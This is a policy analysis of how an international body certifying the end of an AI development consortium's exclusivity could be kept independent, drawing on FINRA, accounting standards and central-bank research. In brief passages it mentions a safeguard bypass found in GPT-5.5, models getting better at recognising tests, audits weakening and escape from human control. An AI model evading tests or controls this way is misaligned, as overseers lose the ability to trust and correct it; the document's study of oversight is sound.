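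Thomas proposes funding the organisation through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum, as percentages of spending on computing, so that nobody could underfund the organisation or let it grow without limit. The organisation could pay its engineers about $1 million a year, which is Thomas's benchmark for skilled AI staff and far more than a civil servant can earn. The supervisor would still approve the budget, which leaves the president some influence within those limits.

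The usual objection to self-regulation is capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The Council on Foreign Relations compares an AI evaluator that companies pay for to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Even a majority of public governors may not prevent capture, because their conflicts of interest can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. Critics of FINRA call this "composition drift".

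Thomas replies that a levy on computing dilutes the influence of any one developer. Developers also want someone to examine their rivals, since each rule costs some firms more than others. If the organisation failed to act, the supervisor could itself write a rule or punish a company. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same money and freedom to hire, but notes that it never has.

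This addresses the worry about money better than the worry about appointments. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any independent candidate by withholding their support. The independent governors would therefore tend to be people the industry found acceptable, even if none of them took a bribe. The levy is also less neutral than it looks, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models.

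Two parts of the design would work badly for a certifying body. An exclusive consortium has no lawful rivals with a competitive reason to want evaluators to scrutinise it, though firms waiting outside would readily supply complaints. A levy on computing would give the body a financial interest in certifying that exclusivity may end, since spending on computing would probably rise once everyone could build frontier systems again.

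Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, doubts that any AI oversight body with a federal supervisor would be free of White House control, and prefers the way accountants write international standards. In 2001 they separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it. Its members work full-time, give up their ties to firms and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who joins the board but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

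That is a closer model for an international certifying body than FINRA, but it did not remove political pressure. In October 2008, as banks were failing, European officials threatened to override one of the board's rules on valuing financial assets. The board skipped its usual consultation and changed the rule within days. Its members had secure salaries, but its standards were of little use unless governments kept applying them.

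The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later the White House announced a voluntary accord with six frontier developers, under which Trump wanted them to do "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The idea of a self-regulatory organisation survives in a weaker form, because the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the companies set one up under the accord, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

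### Access to evidence

A certifying body with a secure budget and loyal staff could still fail because the consortium would control the evidence. Its evaluators would need access to the consortium's models, including versions without safeguards, because safeguards can hide a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon. AI companies frequently give the American testing centre such versions, according to NIST (2026). The evaluators would also need records of training runs and accidents. If the ban covered every large training run outside the consortium, as the MAGIC proposal recommends, the evaluators couldn't run large experiments independently and would have to use the consortium's computers.

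At present AI companies decide what outsiders see. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a company grants access at its discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. Companies do sometimes allow unfavourable findings to be published. Gadinis notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a way round the model's safeguards and published the result.

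METR, an independent evaluator, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four AI companies, according to Gadinis. But a company that controls both access and publication can refuse the next request if it disliked the last assessment.

A consortium could also object to evaluators publishing almost any document they had seen, on the grounds that it might help others build frontier systems, which the ban exists to prevent. Readers would then have to trust the evaluators' judgment that the unpublished evidence supported their conclusion. Many American readers might trust American evaluators, but the Chinese government would be much less likely to accept a certificate based on evidence that only American evaluators had seen. The US government would be similarly reluctant if only Chinese evaluators had seen the evidence.

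Inspectors may also depend on governments to tell them where to look. In 1992 and 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, found that North Korea's plutonium samples did not match its declarations. American satellite photographs showed inspectors two undeclared sites. The IAEA used its legal right to demand a special inspection, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A certifying body could likewise need one state's intelligence to find a hidden computing centre and another state's consent to enter it.

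### Guarantees a treaty could contain

The founding treaty could fix the certifying body's budget for six or seven years at a time, as the European Union does with its own, and require states to pay before each year begins. It could ban earmarked gifts and oblige the other states to cover any share that a state fails to pay. A reserve of two years' spending would keep the body running for four years if a state that paid half the budget stopped contributing. A state in arrears could lose its vote on appointments, as states that owe the UN two years' dues can lose their vote in the General Assembly.

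The body's budget should not depend on whether it certifies that exclusivity can end. If certification closed the body, its staff would lose their jobs by certifying, so the treaty should promise them several years of further work, such as monitoring the developers who enter afterwards.

The body's head should hire staff directly, without asking their home governments, though this would be difficult. In the early 1950s the UN's secretary-general, Trygve Lie, dismissed American staff who had refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communism, and President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans working there. Today, security clearances would let governments block staff in a similar way. Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the American clearances they would need for sensitive cyber or biological tests. An international body would need its own vetting,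 and neither the United States nor China would readily let the other's citizens examine its most dangerous models. The body would also have to recruit from the consortium, where most of the expertise would be, so the treaty should exempt it from the consortium's non-compete clauses.

Inspection rights would have to cover every model version, the original training and accident records, and private interviews with staff. The consortium would have to keep those records and reserve a fixed share of its computing power for the evaluators. If it refused access, a better penalty than withholding certification would be to halt its training runs until the evaluators got what they had asked for, although member states would have to enforce this. Withholding certification alone would benefit a consortium that wanted to keep its monopoly. Treating refusal as proof that exclusivity could safely end would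 be reckless, because the missing records might contain evidence of a disaster.

The treaty could require the certifying body to give its full findings to all member states at the same time and release a public version soon afterwards. The consortium could propose redactions, but a multinational panel chosen by the certifying body would decide on them. The public version should include the vote and the reasons for it. It should also mark each omission, describe the kind of evidence withheld and give a date for reconsidering its release.

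## Whether legal independence changes what institutions do

Tenure rules protected Lisa Cook's seat at the Federal Reserve but not José Bustani's at the OPCW. Famous cases can't show how often such rules hold, because people remember the dramatic ones. To find out, researchers need many institutions, a way to measure how independent each one is, and a result that outsiders can check. Central banks suit this well because nearly every country has one, their charters are public, and statisticians publish inflation rates. Most of the evidence therefore concerns central banks, though some covers other regulators.

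### Turning a charter into a number

Most researchers who measure legal independence still start from the method in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti read central bank charters from up to 72 countries, decade by decade from 1950 to 1989. They scored 16 rules from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence) and sorted them into four groups: the governor's appointment and tenure, the making of policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on lending to the government.

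Lending limits carry half the total weight. A government that can borrow freely from its central bank can finance its spending with new money, regardless of the governor's views on interest rates. The economists chose the weights by judgment, but equal weights produced a similar index.

Turkey in the 1980s shows how the scoring works.

| Group of rules | Weight | What Turkey's charter provided | Group score | Contribution |
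|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | Five-year term, shared appointment, no dismissal over policy, other government posts allowed | 0.52 | 0.104 |
| Policy-making | 0.15 | Bank mainly advised, but the government's final word covered only matters outside the bank's goals | 0.48 | 0.072 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Price stability, alongside compatible aims | 0.60 | 0.090 |
| Lending to government | 0.50 | Loose limits on direct loans, strict ones on buying government securities | 0.38 | 0.189 |
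| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.46 |

Turkey scored 0.50 for the governor's five-year term, 0.75 for sharing the appointment among the bank's board, the executive and the legislature, 0.83 for allowing dismissal only on grounds unrelated to policy, and 0 for letting the governor hold another government post. These average 0.52, which becomes 0.104 after applying the weight of 0.20. In the policy-making group, the rule on who wins a dispute counts for half and the other two rules for a quarter each, so the score is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.48. The eight lending rules are weighted separately and contribute 0.189 in total.

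The United States scored 0.48, almost the same as Turkey. It scored lower than Turkey on the rules about the governor, 0.44 against 0.52, partly because the economists treated the Federal Reserve's chair as dismissible by the president at will. Lawyers might dispute that reading. Cook's case depended on how much protection the word "cause" provides, and anyone scoring a charter has to reduce such questions to a number.

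Because of its weights, the index also barely changes with some legal changes that would matter a great deal to a governor. If Turkey had let its executive dismiss the governor at will, its dismissal score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0, but its total would have fallen by only 0.83 × ¼ × 0.20, or about 0.04, to 0.41. That is still above Australia (0.36) and the United Kingdom (0.27), both of which had far lower inflation.

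Later researchers have covered more countries, years and rules. Romelli (2024) scores 42 features of each central bank's charter, including the bank's control of its own finances and its duty to report. But Eijffinger and de Haan report, in a survey in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, that even indices descended from the 1992 index give some banks very different scores. A small difference between two countries' scores therefore means little.

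### Measuring what happens in practice

A charter can't cover every situation, and officials don't always follow it. From 1950 to 1989, Argentina's central bank governors had a legal term of four years. By custom, they offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. On average they served about a year.

Cukierman and colleagues scored countries on an index of central banks' legal independence and also counted how often each country replaced its central bank governor. A rate of 0.2 changes a year means an average stay of five years. They suspected that independence suffers badly somewhere above 0.20 to 0.25, because governors then change more often than governments and can't pursue a policy past the next election. They found no correlation between countries' rankings on the legal index and on turnover. The length of the governor's legal term and the decade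 together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover.

The table compares the measures for the 1980s. The inflation figures convert the paper's logarithms into ordinary annual rates.

| Country | Legal index | Changes of governor per year | Average inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 51 |
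| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 318 |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0.00 | 38 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |

Turnover among central bank governors distinguishes Turkey from the United States, which the index of legal independence can't do, but it is a misleading measure of independence for Iceland and Japan. Iceland kept the same governor throughout the decade and still had high inflation. A government has no reason to replace a governor who does what it wants, so low turnover doesn't necessarily mean independence. Japan's central bank had a weak charter and changed governors fairly often, but the finance ministry disliked inflation as much as any central banker.

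A simple count of governor changes also mixes routine retirements with political removals. Vuletin and Zhu (2011) separated early removals and the appointment of government allies from ordinary changes at the end of a term, and found that only the political kind raised inflation. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, read the news coverage of changes of governor in 28 countries from 2000 to 2024. They counted India's 2016 change as political. Earlier governors had received two-year extensions, but Raghuram Rajan left after weeks of public attacks. They did not count Switzerland's 2012 change, when Philipp Hildebrand resigned over his wife's currency trading. They judged 38 per cent of the 132 changes to be political. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. A country's score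 on the legal independence index was almost unrelated to how many of its changes were political.

### Independent banks and low inflation

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) contains the best-known finding in this field. It compares an index of central bank independence with average inflation in 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, averaged about 3 per cent inflation, while New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom of the index, averaged about 8 per cent. Textbooks still reprint the paper's chart, as Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence* does.

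Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control of central banks affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence seemed to bring low inflation without harming growth or employment. This supported the case for independence but didn't quite fit Rogoff's theory, in which a central banker who cares less about output lets recessions go deeper. The sample was only 16 countries, so one or two unusual cases can change the result a lot, and a comparison of long-run averages can't show whether inflation fell after a country changed its law.

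Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, applied the 1992 scoring method to a larger sample of 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. She found 345 legal reforms that raised central bank independence and 74 that lowered it. Since 2000, about a quarter of reforms have lowered it, including large cuts in Venezuela, Ecuador and Belarus. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, report a more favorable recent trend in Romelli's data, with 35 increases and only 7 decreases after 2016.

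In Garriga's data, greater legal independence for central banks is associated with lower inflation the following year, including when she limits the comparison to the countries and years in three other datasets. She presents this as a check on her scoring and makes no claim about cause. The result for unemployment depends on the sample. Independence is associated with lower unemployment across all her countries, but not when she uses only the countries and years in her own earlier dataset. In *Central Bank Independence in the World* (2016), which presented that dataset, Garriga had already warned that the apparent effects on inflation, unemployment and growth depended heavily on which countries were included.

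Following the same countries before and after a reform is more informative than comparing different countries at one time. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque did this for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and concluded that legal reforms do improve monetary discipline, according to *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, a brief from the European finance research network SUERF. But a government that strengthens its central bank has often just decided to fight inflation, and it may cut spending or fix the exchange rate in the same year, so the effect of the legal reform is hard to isolate.

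### What else could explain the link

Adam Posen made the most influential version of this objection in the 1990s. He argued that the financial-industry coalition that protects an independent central bank also wants low inflation, so it may be the cause of both the independence and the low inflation. Other economists have made the same argument about public opinion in general. If they are right, copying the German central bank's charter would not give another country Germany's low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists this among the main criticisms of the early studies, along with the subjectivity of the scoring and the possibility that countries with stable economies find it easier to grant independence.

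West Germany fits Posen's account quite well. Its central bank, the Bundesbank, owed its independence to an ordinary statute that a simple majority in parliament could have amended. Many Germans knew what the hyperinflation of 1923 had done to family savings, and a chancellor who attacked the bank would have lost political support. The statute helped the public recognize when a politician was overstepping, but it was the public's reaction that deterred politicians.

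When Cukierman and colleagues analysed industrial and developing countries separately, legal independence predicted lower inflation only in the industrial ones. The effect there was moderate. Their estimates imply inflation of about 4 per cent for a country with Germany's score in the 1980s and about 7.5 per cent for one with Belgium's, although Belgium's actual inflation was lower because it tied its currency to a more stable one. In developing countries, frequent changes of governor predicted high inflation. Predicted inflation was about 28 per cent for a developing country that replaced its governor every two and a half years, as Turkey did, and about 20 per cent for one that did so every five years.

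Cukierman and colleagues compare such charters to "elaborately locked cookie boxes" whose owners break the lock when they get hungry. They also found that causation ran both ways. High turnover of governors in one decade predicted high inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted high turnover. When prices rise quickly, the public blames the bank, and a governor with a bad reputation is easy to dismiss. Turnover remained a strong predictor of inflation when they tried to remove this feedback by using turnover data from the previous decade. That helps, but it can't rule out a common cause, because a country with chaotic politics in one decade often has chaotic politics in the next.

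Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, offer an explanation for the difference between rich and poor countries. Where courts, legislatures and voters already restrain the government, policy is usually tolerable, so a new central bank law can improve little. Where nothing restrains the government, it ignores the law. Reform should therefore have the most effect in countries between these extremes, and their inflation data fit this prediction. They also found what they call a seesaw effect, in which government spending tended to rise where reform had lowered inflation, perhaps because politicians who had lost one way of rewarding supporters turned to another.

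Because the results conflict, much depends on which ones get published. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan checked for publication bias in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010), a meta-analysis of 59 studies. Without such bias, estimates from small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly around the true effect. If most of them find that independence lowers inflation and few find the opposite, journals have probably rejected the other results or researchers have not submitted them. Klomp and de Haan found this kind of bias, but independence was still associated with lower inflation after they corrected for it. In a separate paper that year, they let the effect vary by country in a sample of more than 100 countries and found a significant effect of legal independence in only a minority of them.

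This evidence makes it unlikely that publication bias alone explains the link, and Eijffinger and de Haan report that recent studies mostly find it too. It remains unclear how much of the link the law itself causes, because correcting for publication bias can't remove a flaw that the original studies share, and few of them could rule out Posen's explanation.

### Measuring the pressure itself

Some researchers have avoided the problem of charters by looking for interference directly. Carola Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) recorded each time commercial analysts' country reports described a government pressing its central bank. In an average year, the reports described pressure on about 10 per cent of the 118 banks in the sample, including some that were legally independent. Inflation was higher and lasted longer where the analysts reported pressure. The reports mainly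 capture what governments do in public, however, so the data may miss private pressure such as a phone call from a president.

Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) counts more than 800 meetings and calls between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials, using the presidents' archived daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon accounted for 160 and Bill Clinton for 6. The law governing the Federal Reserve hardly changed between those two presidencies, so its legal index would be almost the same for both. In the 1992 scoring, the United States has 0.48 in all four decades from the 1950s to the 1980s, a period that includes both the inflation of the 1970s and its end under Paul Volcker.

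Presidents contact the Federal Reserve for many reasons, so contact alone doesn't prove pressure. Drechsel used Nixon's contacts with Burns before the 1972 election, a known case of pressure, to identify what pressure looks like in the data, then estimated its effect on the economy. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, was estimated to raise the American price level by more than 8 per cent in the long run, without any lasting gain in output. This estimated effect is very large and relies on one episode. Nixon also imposed wage and price controls and ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, and oil prices jumped in 1973. A statistical model can only partly separate the effects of these events from those of Nixon's pressure on Burns.

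Bolhuis and colleagues studied more episodes, comparing countries that had just replaced a governor for political reasons with countries that had made no change, and adjusting for earlier inflation, growth, interest rates and exchange rates. After a political change, interest rates fell, inflation rose, and growth increased temporarily. The average increases were clear in the first year but imprecisely estimated. Professional forecasters expected interest rates to rise by 0.73 points for each extra point of inflation under ordinary governors, and by about 0.5 points under governors who had arrived through a political change.

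When a political change brought in a governor willing to finance the government or depart from conventional policy, forecasts of inflation five or more years ahead rose by half a percentage point to one point within two years. The forecasts did not change when the new governor was a conventional economist. This result comes from only 18 unconventional appointments, and a government that wants a pliant governor probably has other inflationary plans that could also raise forecasts. Even so, it is better evidence of cause than a comparison of charters, because researchers can compare forecasts before and after a particular date.

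Interference can do harm even when a central bank resists it. Svec and Tortorice (2025), cited by Bolhuis and colleagues, argue that households suspect a central bank has given in when its interest rates match the government's demands. The bank may have chosen those rates on its own judgment. A certifying body could face the same suspicion the first time its finding pleased the most powerful member state.

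### Turkey's dismissals

Turkey's central bank law looked strong in the early 2000s. After a financial crisis in 2001, parliament made price stability the bank's main goal and barred it from lending to the treasury. Governors had five-year terms, and the law allowed their removal only on narrow grounds.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed, against most economic opinion, that high interest rates cause inflation. In July 2018, as Turkey moved to a presidential system, a decree cut the central bank governor's term to four years and gave the president sole power to appoint governors. A year later Erdoğan dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, before the end of his term, and complained that he had refused to cut rates. His successor, Murat Uysal, cut the main rate from 24 per cent to 8.25 per cent in under a year. The lira slid, and in November 2020 Erdoğan replaced Uysal with Naci Ağbal,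 a former finance minister, who raised the rate to 19 per cent. In March 2021, two days after the last increase, Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal, the third governor he had removed in 21 months.

The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had criticised high interest rates in newspaper columns. From September 2021 the bank cut its rate while inflation was climbing. By October 2022 official annual inflation had reached about 85 per cent, and the rate was 10.5 per cent. Erdoğan changed course only after winning re-election in May 2023, when he appointed a conventional finance minister and a new governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan. The rate rose from 8.5 per cent to 45 per cent in about eight months, and to 50 per cent under Erkan's successor, Fatih Karahan.

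Erkan resigned in February 2024 after newspapers reported that her father had interfered in the bank's affairs, which the bank denied. Bolhuis and colleagues treat the resignation as a personal matter because the deputy governor took over and policy did not change. Her departure was still the fifth change of governor since July 2019. That rate, about 1.1 a year, is higher than Argentina's average from 1950 to 1989.

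Erdoğan loosened the law governing Turkey's central bank before he dismissed anyone, which complicates the common claim that Turkey shows legal independence means nothing. The private bank J. Safra Sarasin makes that claim in *Central bank independence under pressure*, noting that Turkey scores well on formal independence. The changes to the law affected the governor's appointment and tenure, which count for only a fifth of the 1992 index, and left the rules on objectives and lending alone. A country can therefore keep a respectable score after giving its president control of the governor, the person who matters most. Turkey's central bank later raised its interest rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent after the president changed his mind, though its statute was no stronger than before.

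Turkey may not be typical of how governments weaken central banks. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan examined about 60 countries from 1996 to 2018 and found that populist governments tended to weaken the bank's legal independence rather than dismiss its governor. Changing the law draws less attention than a dismissal, and its effects outlast the current governor.

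### Regulators without an inflation rate

Competition authorities, telecoms regulators and financial supervisors are closer to a certifying body than central banks are, in that they apply a standard to particular cases and no monthly figure measures how well they do it. Researchers therefore have to judge their practical independence from surveys, officials' careers or contacts with politicians and firms, all of which are rougher measures than an inflation rate.

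Martino Maggetti's *De facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared 16 regulators in Western Europe, scoring each from 0 to 1 on its formal independence and on its independence in practice. It found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Agencies were more independent in practice when they were older, when many political actors had to agree before anyone could change their powers, and when they belonged to networks with regulators from other countries.

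Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) covered a much larger group of agencies from many countries and found that those with stronger formal protection were also more independent in practice. A country's general respect for law mattered too. These findings don't contradict Maggetti's, because formal independence could make independence in practice more likely without being necessary or sufficient for it. A moderate effect would also be easy to miss in Maggetti's sample of only 16 agencies.

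Both papers' findings imply a disadvantage for a new international certifying body, because it would lack the long record that helped Maggetti's older agencies and would have no single legal system to support it. Some of its member states would also respect courts far more than others.

### Which protections seem to matter

The link between legal independence and low inflation remains mainly a correlation, because the studies of charters mostly compare countries that also differ in their politics, courts and public opinion. The evidence that interference does damage is stronger than the evidence that statutes prevent it, because Drechsel, like Bolhuis and colleagues, studied what followed particular acts of pressure or replacement.

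When Cukierman and colleagues tested groups of central bank charter rules separately in industrial countries, limits on lending alone predicted inflation about as well as the whole index. The rules on the governor's tenure, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives added nothing significant. This is discouraging for the design of a certifying body, which would not lend and would most obviously copy the rules on long terms and protection from dismissal. Tenure rules may still have an effect that the study could not detect, because governors in industrial countries rarely lost their jobs early under any charter.

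The lending rules may have worked because they are easy to check. A statute that forbids loans to the treasury, or caps them at a share of its revenue, leaves a government little room to argue about whether the bank has broken it, whereas a rule that allows removal for "cause" leaves plenty of room for argument. The closest equivalents for a certifying body would be a ban on earmarked gifts, a fixed date for each state's payment, or a requirement that the consortium hand over every training record.

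Who is appointed to run a central bank seems to matter at least as much as how long they may stay. Vuletin and Zhu found harm from appointing allies as well as from removing governors early, and Bolhuis and colleagues found the worst results when a political change brought in someone with unconventional views. Bolhuis and colleagues also describe work by Ioannidou and colleagues (2022), who found that reforms giving central banks more freedom over policy went together with more political appointments. A government that can no longer give orders has more reason to choose someone who will do what it wants without them. Garriga's figures suggest that legislators have left governments able to do this. Since 2000, reforms have generally strengthened central banks' control of policy, their focus on prices and the limits on lending, but not the rules protecting governors, which have on average become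 weaker in Latin America.

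## Whether the central-bank argument fits a certifying body

Most of the evidence on political insulation comes from central banks, so it applies to a certifying body only as far as the two jobs are alike. The economists' argument assumes that politicians' bias has a known direction, that society agrees on the aim, that the public can measure results, that decisions recur and that the delegation is hard to revoke. A treaty could probably secure the last condition, but the other four are doubtful for a certifying body.

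### Which way the pressure pushes

Inflation bias always pushes toward higher inflation, but a certifying body would face pressure both to certify too early and to certify too late. A simple model shows why this difference matters, though its numbers are only illustrative.

Let p be the chance that ending exclusivity now is unsafe. Let B be the benefit to the world of ending it and H the harm if it proves unsafe. On average the world gains B − pH, so a body that cared only about the world would end exclusivity when

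p < B/H.

With B = 1 and H = 100, the threshold is 1 per cent.

Suppose the people deciding, or a state that controls them, also gain privately from one of the two decisions. A private gain of 4 from ending exclusivity, perhaps because a state's own companies are ready to build, raises the threshold to (1 + 4)/100, or 5 per cent. If p were 3 per cent, they would end exclusivity even though the world would lose 2 on average. A private gain of 0.9 from keeping exclusivity lowers the threshold to (1 − 0.9)/100, or 0.1 per cent. If p were 0.5 per cent, they would keep it and the world would miss an average gain of 0.5.

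Rogoff's remedy for inflation was an appointee who disliked it more than society did. The equivalent here is someone who counts the harm double.

| Decision-maker's estimate of the harm | No private gain | Gains 4 from ending exclusivity | Gains 0.9 from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as society's (H = 100) | 1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Twice society's (H = 200) | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Five times society's (H = 500) | 0.2% | 1% | 0.02% |

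Counting the harm H twice offsets more than half of the pressure to end exclusivity, and counting it five times would offset all of it. But if the pressure is to keep the monopoly, the extra weight on harm moves the threshold further from 1 per cent. The founders would therefore have to guess which side will press harder when the decision is made, perhaps ten years later.

A cautious appointee may still be a reasonable choice. Doubling H changes the decision when p is between 2.5 and 5 per cent if the pressure is to end exclusivity, but only in the much narrower range between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent if the pressure is to keep it. The choice gets worse as safety research succeeds, because p should then fall towards the range where extra caution only prolongs a monopoly.

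### Disagreement about the harm

Governments disagree only a little about the right inflation rate, and most rich countries with an inflation target have chosen about 2 per cent. Governments' views on B and H could differ far more. A state that thinks early release could cause human extinction might put H at 1,000, which gives a threshold of 0.1 per cent. A poorer state that badly wants new medicines, and doubts the extinction risk, might put B at 3 and H at 60, which gives 5 per cent.

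The two private gains produced these same thresholds. An observer who saw a member vote to end exclusivity at a 4 per cent risk couldn't tell whether that member was acting for private gain or sincerely held the poorer state's view. Who should set the acceptable risk is a question about legitimacy, but even if the states agreed on a figure, the body would still have to estimate p.

### Measuring safety

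Anyone can compare a central bank's promises with the monthly inflation figures, and outsiders can check the figures too. From 2007 Argentina's government published inflation rates that were far too low. Private economists collected their own price data and estimated a rate about twice as high. When the government fined them, opposition members of Congress published the estimates for them.

AI safety has no agreed index, and researchers struggle to measure even AI capability, which they have been trying to measure for much longer. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) contrasts AI benchmarks with temperature. A degree Celsius is always the same size, but one more point on a benchmark can mean a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Researchers can therefore usually use a benchmark to rank two models, but not to work out how far apart they are.

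METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt at a meaningful unit of AI capability. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

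Part of the difficulty is that calibrating long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Two people each attempting fifty 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours between them. Cotra (2026) described the result in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks, and METR had guessed how long a person would take on many of the longest ones. METR has since added harder tasks, but models will presumably exhaust those too.

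METR's method measures the trend in AI capability more reliably than the level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. Such an error matters little to someone who only wants to know whether progress is speeding up, but a certifying body would have to decide whether AI had reached a particular level.

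Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A treaty clause that treated each doubling as an equal increase in danger would be wrong.

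Some dangerous abilities also can't be graded against known answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Devising a new way to escape human control would probably be hard to verify too.

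In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a simpler yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers record it at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. It can also show a change in the pace of progress. Using OpenAI's figures for 13 models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

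Perplexity is probably the closest thing AI has to an inflation rate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but notes that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining result but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity alone would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

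Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that this lowers Anthropic's perplexity per token, which would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every company on one shared dataset.

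Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite, so the model would look incapable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and sometimes it would be unclear what counted as cheating. For example, a company might change how its model splits up text for a good technical reason. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and note that Pachocki doesn't name such a party.

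A certifying body would need to assess both how capable AI systems are and whether people can control them, and the measures of control are even cruder than those of capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well people oversee the company's AI agents, alongside measures of AI's share of AI research and the division of computing power. Pachocki expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve, and expects models to become better at recognising tests. The evidence about control could therefore weaken as the certification decision approached.

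Even with good access, evaluators may disagree about what the evidence shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential company evidence. Much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

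This undermines the argument for delegation, because a promise reassures people only if they can tell whether it was kept. Philip Keefer and David Stasavage argue in *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments* that central bank independence doesn't solve the commitment problems that arise when citizens are imperfectly informed. A member of a certifying body who privately estimated p at 5 per cent could announce 1 per cent, and nobody could prove that the member was lying. If the member states had promised a fixed date instead, everyone could see whether they kept to it.

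### A decision that may come only once

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, so it can correct a mistake about six weeks later, and the public can judge it on some eighty decisions over a decade. A certifying body might make its most important decision only once. Its members would then have little reason to protect their reputation for the sake of later decisions, and they couldn't use what they learned from a mistake to make a better decision next time.

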